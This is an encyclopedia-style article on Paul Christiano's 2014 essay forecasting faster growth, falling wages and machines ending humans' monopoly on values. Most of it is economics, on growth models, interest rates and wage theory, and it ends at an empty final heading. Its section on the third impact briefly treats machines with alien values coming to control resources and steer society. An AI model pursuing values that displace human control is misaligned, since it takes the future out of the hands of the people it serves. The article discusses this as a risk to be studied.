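# Paul Christiano's essay "Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence"

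## What the essay claims and how it compares the three impacts

*Three impacts of machine intelligence* is a short essay that the American computer scientist Paul Christiano published on his blog, Rational Altruist, in 2014. It is about what will happen to society once machines can do everything that people can do. Christiano thinks three effects will be larger than all the others: economic growth will speed up, human wages will fall, and human values will stop being the only thing that shapes the future.

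Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science when he wrote the essay. He finished his doctorate in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he came to run the team working on the alignment of language models (getting them to act as people intend). He had moved to the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him. He became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and as of 2026 he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

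Christiano says that little in the essay is new. The claims about growth and wages appear in the economist Robin Hanson's speculation about an economy of "emulations", software copies of human brains. He picked up many of the other points from the researcher Carl Shulman, and most of them are older still. Christiano wanted to collect the ideas in one place and get people to discuss the three impacts separately. People arguing about AI often conflate them, so someone who fears for human control over the future seems to oppose economic growth, and someone who looks forward to a world without work seems unworried about who runs it. Christiano himself looks forward to a world without work and fears for human control over it.

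### The three claims

All three forecasts are conditional on human-level AI, meaning machines that can do everything a human can do, as well as a human. Christiano thinks the chance of this happening in his lifetime is more than 1 in 5. He stresses that his wage forecast describes what will have happened by the time such machines exist, and that he isn't predicting wages over the next few years.

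Christiano expects the annual growth rate of total output to rise at least tenfold, and probably further, until severe resource shortages set in. A rise from 3% to 30% a year, for example, would cut the time output takes to double from about 23 years to under three. He expects some four-year periods to bring more change than the last two hundred years.

Christiano expects wages to fall, probably very far, because machines will do the same work as people. He expects that most people will not have jobs, and that those who do will mostly provide services that customers value because a human provides them. He hopes that people will still be rich in absolute terms. If they are, it will mainly be because they own some of the machines, so their income will come from capital (the machines, land and buildings used in production) rather than from wages.

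The claim about values is the most abstract. Christiano uses "values" to mean any aims that resources serve, from a moral ideal to one person's self-interest. He writes that humans trying to influence the future are currently the only goal-oriented process that shapes the course of society. That may change once machines make decisions too. The machines might serve human interests, share human values or have other values that are worthwhile in themselves. They might also push society in directions that people find uninteresting or less valuable. This claim does not cover accidents, and the essay has no separate heading for them. A machine that fails and kills people does harm, but it doesn't change whose goals steer society.

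Christiano thinks none of the three impacts is likely to come in a discrete jump. Growth has been accelerating for a long time. He expects wages to begin falling, probably unequally, long before everyone becomes unemployable. Firms can already control resources and pursue goals in ways that no individual would, and he expects this potential to rise steadily with automation.

The essay compares the three impacts as follows.

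| | Growth accelerates | Wages fall | Human values lose their monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely | Relatively likely | Relatively likely; the most robust of the three | More speculative |
| Effect on human welfare | Significant and positive | Significant and positive | Probably negative |
| Cost of preventing it | Large losses for living people | Large losses: needless work, and machine output forgone | Much smaller than for the other two |
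| Chance that people prevent it | Low | Low | Higher, through regulation or cooperation among researchers |
| Importance in the long run | Lower | Lower | Highest |

Readers may be surprised that Christiano rates falling wages as positive. He counts the end of work as a gain because he sees no point in making work for people when machines can do it. But people with neither a wage nor a share in the machines would not gain, and he only hopes that there will be few of them.

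### Why the third impact ranks first

Christiano ranks the least certain impact first, partly because preventing it would require less sacrifice. Holding down growth, he argues, would require unprecedented coordination between countries and impose large losses on people now alive. He compares this with environmental problems, where cooperation often fails even though the harms are clearer, averting them takes less sacrifice, and cooperation is easier. A ban on replacing workers would face the same problems. Rules about which values machines act on would demand less, since society could keep the growth and the automation. He adds that, on some moral views, the harm from having no such rules might be much larger.

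People may not act even when acting would require little sacrifice. Christiano guesses that most people don't much care whether the agents who hold resources share their long-term values, and that they won't do much to keep resources away from machines with alien values. He claims that coordination is more likely to succeed here than in the other two cases, but those are nearly hopeless, so it could still fail in all three.

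The rest of the reason is how long each effect lasts. Christiano only asserts this in the essay, but less than two months later he argued for it at length in *On progress and prosperity* (2014), which took up a theme from an earlier post on his blog, *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013). He was arguing against an inference he heard from academics, engineers and philanthropists, that because progress has made life much better so far, speeding it up must be among the most valuable things anyone can do.

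Christiano accepts that progress and welfare have historically risen together and asks why. He argues that better technology improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them develop the next technology. This explains the whole observed link, but it cannot continue forever, because physical limits will force growth down to a very modest rate long before civilisation ends. People born after that point will live in what he calls a "saturated" world, and it will matter little to them whether their ancestors reached it a century earlier. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, and then all the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

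A change of direction is different, because a society that puts its resources to uses nobody values goes on doing so for as long as its values last. In a May 2014 post, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano gave a reason these values might last. Who was rich a thousand years ago has had a small, or at least unpredictable, effect on today's world, but who holds resources soon after human-level AI arrives may matter for a very long time. Christiano also applied the general argument to AI, arguing that faster progress would greatly benefit people alive today, but that understanding where AI is going is probably more important, because it lowers the chance that things go badly and does more than make AI arrive sooner.

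The philosopher Nick Bostrom had put numbers on this kind of reasoning a decade earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). He estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, if an advanced civilisation settled it. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still puts safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can affect last for years or decades. If a future could last a billion years or more, one percentage point of its probability is worth at least ten million years of it, so he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. His definition of existential risk covers extinction and any outcome that permanently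 and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life. A future shaped by worthless values would fit the second part of that definition.

Both arguments depend on the moral premise that the welfare of people who do not yet exist counts for about as much as the welfare of people who do. Bostrom argues that someone who instead cares only about people now alive, and those who will come to exist anyway, should give more weight to speed, since fast progress might come in time to save the living from old age. Christiano also thinks the usual case for progress is right and decisive for anyone concerned only with the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred, which is why he calls the disagreement painful. A reader with that shorter horizon could accept every forecast in the essay and still give growth top priority.

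### Whether speed itself changes the risk

The main reply to this argument is that a speed-up also changes how likely people are to survive to see the future it brings forward. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), shows that the value of a speed-up depends heavily on what ends human history. If the end comes at a fixed date, as with an asteroid, advancing all progress by a year replaces one year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, higher quality. If progress itself causes the end, through some invention that destroys its makers, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity simply loses a year. Ord does not say which is more likely.

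In the comments on the essay, a reader pointed out that some dangers, such as a supervolcano or a visit from aliens, would sooner or later arrive on a fixed date, and people would have to face them with whatever technology they had by then. Christiano answered that an extra year of progress is worth exactly one year's worth of such dangers, which he put at less than 0.01% a year in total. He thought that working on the dangers directly would buy more safety for the same money, given how little anyone spends on it.

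That answer covers natural disasters. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) add the dangers from existing technology. They object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, stagnation means living with it indefinitely, while growth can bring protective technology sooner and make people rich enough to pay more for safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) note that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration is itself a source of danger.

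The last exception is the most relevant to AI. In a passage from the 2025 paper quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the two economists distinguish state risk, which builds up while a society stays at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from the experiments that take it to the next level. Moving faster reduces state risk but can increase transition risk. For example, suppose a society must carry out N experiments to reach safety and does r of them a year, so that the transition takes N/r years. A state risk of δ a year adds up to δN/r, which falls as r rises. If each experiment carries the same small risk c, transition risk is cN at any speed, so going faster doesn't increase it. But if the yearly risk from experiments grows with the square of their rate, as cr², because people have less time to notice mistakes, total transition risk is crN,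 which rises with speed. Combined risk is then lowest at r = √(δ/c), a finite speed that is above zero whenever there is any state risk.

Where AI falls on this scale is disputed. A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* describes two opposing positions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power, so slower growth is safer. Bostrom's picture of technologies as balls drawn from an urn, one of which may be fatal, suggests that speed is neutral, since drawing faster does not change which balls are inside. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), model a harsher case in which the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption in an AI-run economy. Whether a planner should accept that economy depends on how quickly extra consumption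 loses its value. If it does so fast enough (in their notation, if θ is above one), the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast the economy grows.

These models are about catastrophe, mostly extinction, while Christiano's third impact is a change in who or what steers the future. But it looks more like a transition than a state, since it would happen as automation spreads, and people would need time to work out which values to give machines and to agree on rules. If so, moving faster adds to the risk, and his claim that speed hardly matters in the long run is too simple. This correction does not change his ranking, though, because it makes growth matter for the long run mainly through its effect on risks like the third impact.

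### Dates, versions and reprints

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates Christiano's essay to 23 August 2014. The reprint on effectivealtruism.org is dated 23 August 2013, but that year is wrong. The essay mentions that "Humans Need Not Apply", a film about machines replacing workers, has been making the rounds, and the video maker CGP Grey didn't release it until 13 August 2014.

The estimated chance of human-level AI in Christiano's lifetime also varies between copies of the essay. It is more than 1 in 5 in two copies, including the one on effectivealtruism.org, and more than 1 in 4 in the version Christiano posted on Medium, which the donor website Giving Compass excerpted. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't contradict each other.

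Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the website with the wrong date. Its reprint adds a closing section that directs readers to a job board and a fund for long-term causes. Material from the same website grew into the second edition of the Centre's *Effective Altruism Handbook*. Max Dalton (2018) presented the book as an introduction to the movement's core ideas in *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*. Readers disagreed about how much of it was about AI. One calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes, although only 16% of the movement's members had named it as their top cause in a survey. Another replied that about two-thirds of the staff at organisations within the movement worked for ones that focused on the far future. A third objected that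 this count left out everyone fighting poverty from inside a government or an ordinary charity. Dalton defended the space given to AI by saying that the subject was unusual and easy to misunderstand. He also apologised for not consulting more widely and promised to label the book as the Centre's own project.

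## Why economic growth might accelerate

Christiano gives three reasons to expect faster growth: machines will take over research, machines will build more machines, and growth has sped up before. The first two match a distinction in the economists Trammell and Korinek's review of the literature on AI and growth. In some models, AI lets capital "self-replicate" because machines produce goods. In others, it lets capital "self-improve" because machines also produce knowledge. Trammell and Korinek conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both.

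### Automated research

Suppose that a year of human research halves the cost of having machines do research. The same budget then buys twice as much research, so the next halving takes six months and the one after that takes three. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, the cost would halve infinitely many times within two years. Christiano calls this the stereotyped story and thinks reality is very unlikely to be so simple.

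The main complication is that discoveries may get harder to make. Suppose each halving needs d times as much research as the one before. The budget still buys twice as much research after each halving, so after n halvings the next one takes (d/2)ⁿ years.

| d | Years taken by the first five halvings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, 0.32 | Progress accelerates, and all the halvings fit into four years |
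| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Costs halve once a year |
| 2.5 | 1, 1.25, 1.56, 1.95, 2.44 | Progress slows, and the eleventh halving takes over nine years |

If research spending stays constant, progress accelerates only if d is below 2. The threshold is higher if society spends more on research as it gets richer. For example, if spending rises by half with every halving of costs, the amount of research triples each time, and progress accelerates as long as d is below 3.

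Christiano expects diminishing returns to stop the acceleration only very far past human level, but he leaves the case for that to another post. He also mentions that work can be cheap without being fast. For example, a laboratory with a thousand cheap researchers may still have to wait a month for an experiment to finish.

### Machines that build machines

The second argument works even if technology doesn't improve. In a standard growth model, output is Y = K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the machines without doubling the workers raises output by less than double. Each further investment therefore adds less output, until investment only replaces worn-out machines and equips new workers. From then on, output grows no faster than the workforce.

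If machines can do everything workers do, labour drops out and output becomes Y = AK, where A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Let society invest a share s of its output, and let a fraction δ of its machines wear out each year. The growth rate is then

g = sA − δ,

and population appears nowhere in it. Christiano thinks robots could produce more robots much faster than people have children, at least until resources run short.

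That is enough to make growth independent of population, but it doesn't guarantee a tenfold rise in the growth rate. Suppose a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, society invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then about 3.3%, close to today's rate. With the same investment and wear, 30% growth would require a dollar of capital to produce $1.40 a year, which means machines would have to produce their own value in less than nine months. Otherwise, society would have to invest a much larger share of its output.

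### The historical record

Christiano puts the doubling time of the economy at more than 1,500 years around ten thousand years ago, about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 years in the twentieth. His own graph levels off at about 25 years, which is the better figure. *Eureka all day long* (2025), a magazine article on AI and growth, puts average growth in world output at 2.8% a year in the twentieth century, which doubles output every 25 years. A doubling time of 15 years would need 4.7%. The article puts growth at 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820 and at an average of only 0.1% before that, so a doubling time near 150 years fits the eighteenth century better than the seventeenth, though the acceleration is large on either set of figures.

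An economy with a constant growth rate follows an exponential curve. If the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger, the curve can be hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date. In Christiano's data, the growth rate has doubled about once for every one and a half doublings of the economy. At the current rate, the next doubling of the growth rate would take about 40 years. Each later one would take half as long as the last, so the total time would be 40 + 20 + 10 + … = 80 years. Christiano says that extrapolating the data from before 1950 gives an infinite population sometime in the twenty-first century.

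No real economy will get there, and growth has not kept accelerating since 1950. Christiano concludes only that much faster growth shouldn't surprise anyone, since the slowdown may be temporary, like earlier ones. He doesn't think the extrapolation gives a robust prediction.

Whether this break in the trend is temporary depends on what drove the earlier acceleration. One explanation is that richer societies used to support more people, who had more ideas, which made society richer still. That loop weakened when people in rich countries began having fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI could restore it, because an economy can use its output to add AI workers even when higher output no longer leads to more people. The historical argument therefore depends on the other two, because the old trend is a reason to expect acceleration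 only if machines can take the place of population growth.

Besiroglu also defended the historical argument in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy published by Asterisk. He pointed out that growth sped up after both the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Clancy argued that a model becomes less reliable the further it is taken from the conditions it was built to explain. Catch-up growth is also weak evidence here, since those countries could copy existing technology.

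### What four years of change would require

If change means the proportional rise in output, Christiano's forecast that four years could bring more change than the last two hundred would require much more than a tenfold rise in growth. The rates in *Eureka all day long* imply that world output rose between 36-fold and 118-fold from 1814 to 2014, assuming 2.8% growth after 2000. The range is wide because the article doesn't say how quickly growth climbed to the 1.9% it had reached by the end of the nineteenth century. Matching that rise in four years would take growth of about 145% to 230% a year, fifty to eighty times the twentieth-century rate. A tenfold rise in growth, to 28% a year, would less than triple output in four years.

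The two forecasts are consistent if "change" means the amount of output added. Each doubling adds more output than all previous growth combined, and growth of only 19% a year doubles output in four years.

Christiano (2018) returned to four-year doublings in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. He argues that takeoff will probably be slow, because before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the economy. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Bostrom, by contrast, uses "slow" only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

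Later writers mostly replaced the comparison with a fixed threshold. Tom Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), published by the funder now called Coefficient Giving, defines explosive growth as at least 30% a year. The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed the report and found it balanced on both the historical data and the choice of growth models. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to growth of this kind, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and found none decisive. *The limits to explosive growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes both reports as useful thought experiments with limited methods. It says that even the usual growth of 3.5% a year, continued for a century, would make the world economy about thirty times bigger and require enormous changes in how it uses resources.

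### Bottlenecks

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and show that a textbook model produces it once capital replaces labour. They also think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

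Christiano asks readers to start with people's future wealth and then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would be a huge change for a country used to 2%. An economy growing by 16.6% a year would be ten times as big after 15 years and a hundred times as big after 30.

Their main economic reason is that AI won't automate everything people want to buy. Some jobs are messy, some services depend on a relationship with another person, and some goods need scarce physical inputs. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on the rest, so further progress in the automated sectors adds less and less to total output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, an earlier paper on the same problem, traces the idea to the economist William Baumol, who observed that sectors with rapid productivity growth often shrink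 as a share of the economy.

Suppose people consume everything in fixed proportions, and machines take over half of all work at no cost. If the displaced workers all move to the other half, output doubles and then stops growing, because the remaining work still needs people. Doubling over 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year. If machines take over 80% of the work, output can rise fivefold, or about 11% a year over the same period. Real consumers are more flexible, so these ceilings are too low, but the unautomated work still matters far out of proportion to its size.

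Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure the effect with a model of the US economy divided into tasks. They found that, within tasks, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, so automation helps mainly by moving work to the faster-improving machines. Even so, Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's results suggest output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100.

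Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reaches a very different result. In its model, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year once AI has automated roughly 50–70%. Growth can be fast for a short time even if the total gain in output is limited. In the fixed-proportions example, automating 30% of tasks could raise output by at most 43%, but if output rose that much in two years, growth would be about 20% a year. Growth would then stay fast only if AI kept automating more tasks.

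Demand could also limit growth. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that automation on this scale would raise the share of output that goes into investment and shrink the consumer market, so AI innovation might not earn enough to continue. Moll and Imas also list the need for buyers among the assumptions behind explosive growth, along with fast automation across the whole economy, explosive technological progress from automated research, and no cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value. They argue that all these assumptions must hold at once. This is less demanding than it sounds because the assumptions aren't independent. Automated research, for instance, would also speed up automation elsewhere.

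The dispute is largely about timing. Moll and Imas explicitly leave open what the economy will look like in 2080 or 2100, while Christiano's forecast starts when machines can do everything people can. Messy jobs would no longer hold back growth then, but scarce materials and a preference for human company still could.

Moll has also bet on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and a partner win if inflation-adjusted US output per person does not grow by at least 15% in any single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three opponents, including the philosopher William MacAskill. At those odds, the opponents break even on average if the chance of explosive growth is 20%.

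### What interest rates imply

A commenter on Christiano's essay, probably the economist Basil Halperin, accepted its forecasts but couldn't reconcile them with the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. Governments could borrow at low rates for 30 years, and some for 50 or 100. The commenter argued that if growth was going to accelerate and push up interest rates, those bonds were massively overpriced. The commenter could think of possible explanations, such as one firm capturing all the gains, but they were more elaborate.

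Someone, probably Christiano, replied that markets considered an AI boom unlikely. The writer was betting against 30-year US government bonds as a very small part of a portfolio built around such a boom. He thought investors priced these bonds badly because they get almost no feedback on such distant questions, and because correcting the price ties up money for decades. The first commenter objected that a market that can't price distant payments can't price shares either, since only about 20% of the stock market's value comes from the next ten years of dividends. The reply was that this figure leaves out the money companies spend buying back their own shares, and that including it raises the figure to about 40%. Investors also get quick feedback on which companies do better than others, so the relative prices of shares are probably more reliable than their overall level.

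Halperin later developed the objection with two co-authors. The 2023 forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish uses a standard equation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation), ρ measures how much people prefer having things now, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. A high chance of extinction also raises r, through ρ, because people value savings less if they may not live to use them.

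Actual rates were far below that. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors could make very large profits by betting on higher rates. They also found that higher real rates had tended to come before faster growth, but warned that their data covered only a few countries and overlapping periods.

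The jump to 31% assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. Rates rise much less if investors are uncertain, because a bond's payout is worth very little to someone who has become extremely rich. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of 30% growth for 30 years and a 90% chance of 2% growth. With the same σ and ρ, the 30-year rate rises only from 3% to about 3.35%. If they see a 50% chance of explosive growth, it rises to about 5.3%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not think explosive growth was likely, but they hardly rule out that investors gave it a 10% chance.

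Some critics of the post argued that even investors who foresaw transformative AI would not bet on it through interest rates, because the payoff would come when they were either dead or too rich for the money to matter. They might spend more of their own money, but tens of millions of people would have to do the same before rates moved. Others answered that some investors expect wealth to matter after transformative AI arrives, and that many had already profited from AI by buying shares. If traders expect rates to rise eventually and still want the profits, their trades should push rates up in advance.

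More recent evidence complicates the link between growth and interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around the dates of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, including those on inflation-protected bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that crowdsourced forecasters treated as good news for AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, but the equation implies that yields should have risen if investors expected to share in explosive growth. Investors may instead be saving more because they fear losing their jobs or expect the gains to go to other people. Chow and colleagues had noted that the risk of a disaster short of extinction is also thought to lower rates.

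### Measured effects so far

AI has so far made little difference to total output. Bank of America put its effect at 0.1%, against world growth of 3.5%, but expected the eventual productivity boom to be perhaps ten times larger (Fortune, 2026). That would only match the effect of broadband, which added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, according to *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). The same article cites three growth scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, all below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

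These figures are weak evidence about an economy with human-level AI. Evidence from AI research is more relevant, because the acceleration in Christiano's first argument begins with research. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of automation, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against equating automated tasks with faster progress. He notes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hardest to specify, such as connecting one task to the next, so even fully automating the individual tasks would not cause a sudden jump in progress.

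If he is right, human work sets a minimum time for each halving of costs. If every halving needed a month of human judgement, for example, costs could still halve twelve times a year, but no faster, however cheap the machines became.

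## Why human wages might fall

Christiano's wage forecast applies once machines can do everything people can do, so rising wages over the next decade would not contradict it. He accepts that automation has not displaced people so far, but treats this as evidence only about the near term, since no earlier machine could do everything. He knows of few serious objections to the forecast.

### From complement to substitute

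Machines complement workers when they make their labour more valuable, and substitute for them when they do the work instead. Christiano gives the example of horses, which were complemented by carriages and later replaced by motor vehicles. He expects the same to happen to people, but to some sooner than others, with wages falling for many kinds of worker while rising for a shrinking group whom machines still complement, until nobody is left in that group.

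Hanson had modelled this mathematically more than a decade earlier, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output in the model depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. The labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to do people's jobs, and both these machines and ordinary computers get steadily cheaper. At first the intelligent machines are too expensive for anyone to buy, so people supply all the labour. Cheaper ordinary computers raise output per person, and wages rise with it.

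This changes once a machine worker is worth buying. The machine must earn enough to cover the interest on its purchase price, plus the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Suppose a machine that can do one person's job costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The machine must earn about $40,000 a year. A person in the same job can't earn more than that for long, because employers would buy machines instead. Two years later, the machine costs $50,000 and needs to earn only $20,000. If interest rates hold steady, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

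If a machine does a job for $40 an hour and its cost halves five times, the most a person can charge for that job is $40 ÷ 2⁵ = $1.25 an hour. With a halving every two years, this takes ten years, but estimates of the pace vary enormously. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) reproduces data showing that the price of microprocessors, adjusted for quality, fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Five halvings at 8% a year would take over 40 years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which would mean five halvings in about 16 months. However, that figure comes from benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and doing well on a benchmark is easier than doing a whole job.

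In a more realistic version of the model, Hanson lets people's advantage over computers vary from job to job. Computers first take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest. If people are three times as productive as a computer in the next job to be taken over, employers pay a person three times what they pay for the use of a computer. With computer prices halving every two years, wages hold steady only if this advantage doubles every two years as people move into the jobs where it is largest. Wages must eventually fall if the advantage has an upper limit. Christiano's condition sets one, because people have no advantage over a machine that does every job as well as they do.

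### When wages rise and when they fall

The two most important questions in Trammell and Korinek's survey are whether machines are perfect substitutes for people and whether production needs something that investment cannot increase, such as land. If machines are perfect substitutes, a fixed number of them can replace a worker, however many machines there already are. The table gives the survey's long-run results for an economy in which technology mainly improves machines.

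| Machines as substitutes for people | Fixed resource needed? | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect | No | Rise rapidly | Falls towards zero |
| Perfect | No | Stagnate | Falls towards zero |
| Close but imperfect | Yes | May rise or fall | Falls towards zero |
| Perfect | Yes | Fall towards zero | Falls towards zero |

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants raise the existing population's total earnings if they bring different skills. If they have the same skills, wages are unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. But if land is fixed, each worker has less of it to work with, and wages fall.

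Labour's share of income falls in every row, so that prediction is much more robust than the prediction that wages will fall. Machines that can do everything people can do belong in the rows for perfect substitutes, where wages may stagnate rather than fall. The fixed resource may also take a very long time to lower wages much. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5%. If that share stayed at 5% and technology did not improve, workers, machines and other capital could all grow a millionfold before wages halved, since 1,000,000^(−0.05) is about 0.5. Wages would fall faster if resources became a tighter constraint and took a larger share of income.

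Wages can also fall without a shortage of land, because people need equipment to work, and investors may move their money from equipment into robots as robots improve. In Trammell and Korinek's model, when equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that still employs people, wages there rise only if the technology people use improves more than half as fast as the robots do. That technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, which would be enough only if robots improved by less than 4% a year.

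### A model with higher wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages, though not about labour's share of income. He assumes that machines can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as may be true of producing energy or food. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, may stay with people. In both kinds of work, a worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

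That value is above zero, but it stops rising while output continues to grow. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that civilisation might build. Eight billion brains would provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of that computing power.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. He argues that some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less outside the zone than they could produce inside it, moving them into it would raise total output, which cannot happen in an efficient economy. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because people in the zone would have to compete with machines for them.

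Thompson and colleagues, replying to Restrepo, add that he starts from an economy with no automation. Workers might still lose in the move from today's partial automation to full automation. In Restrepo's model, people earn a premium if they can do something machines can't yet do, and they lose it when machines learn the last task their skill covers. Wages could therefore fall far below their peak, as Christiano expects, and still end up higher than they were before AI.

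### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

Some economists object that people will always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, meaning that using a person for it gives up less other output than using a machine would. Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, republished 2026). Suppose a doctor produces $200 of value in an hour, and a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 doing the same job or $2,000 doing engineering. The computing power should go to engineering, so the doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it.

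The example shows why the doctor has work, but her pay could still fall. If computing power became so plentiful that the same amount produced only $200 in any use, including medicine, her hour would be worth $40. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is consistent with any wage, including one too low to buy food.

Smith replies that AI will never become plentiful in this sense, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. But in Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of computing power falls as the supply grows and then levels off. Zhu (2026) also argues in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* that the market for computing power will set the wage for cognitive work. Smith is right that scarcity protects workers, but that protection lasts only while demand for computing power keeps up with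 supply.

Smith himself makes an exception for energy, which both people and machines need. AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He thinks governments would probably prevent this, and he now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages high for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more machines will have to share the same land and energy. In an economy without machines that can replace workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and the resulting shortage of labor would push wages back up. If machines can replace workers, wages can fall to the cost of running one. Barnett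 guesses that the chance of wages falling below human subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

### Work that people want from people

Christiano acknowledges that people may still pay for services because a human provides them. Trammell and Korinek give childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as examples. Restrepo suspects that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch in most cases, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless team of superhuman ones were available. Thompson and colleagues reply that computing power could not replace athletes, because spectators pay partly to see human struggle.

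Enough demand for services performed by humans could prove the forecast of falling wages wrong. Hanson considers an economy in which output doubles every 27 months and labour's share drops from 25% to 5%, then stays there because people keep buying these services. If the drop happened all at once, wages would fall by 80%. With the population growing by 1.5% a year, as he assumes, they would recover in about five and a half years and then keep rising.

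The open question is how much people would spend on human services. The forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people differ from horses because people will own the AIs and spend some of the proceeds on each other's services. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car. Even if total spending stayed high, it might go to a few famous athletes and musicians.

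### Wages and income

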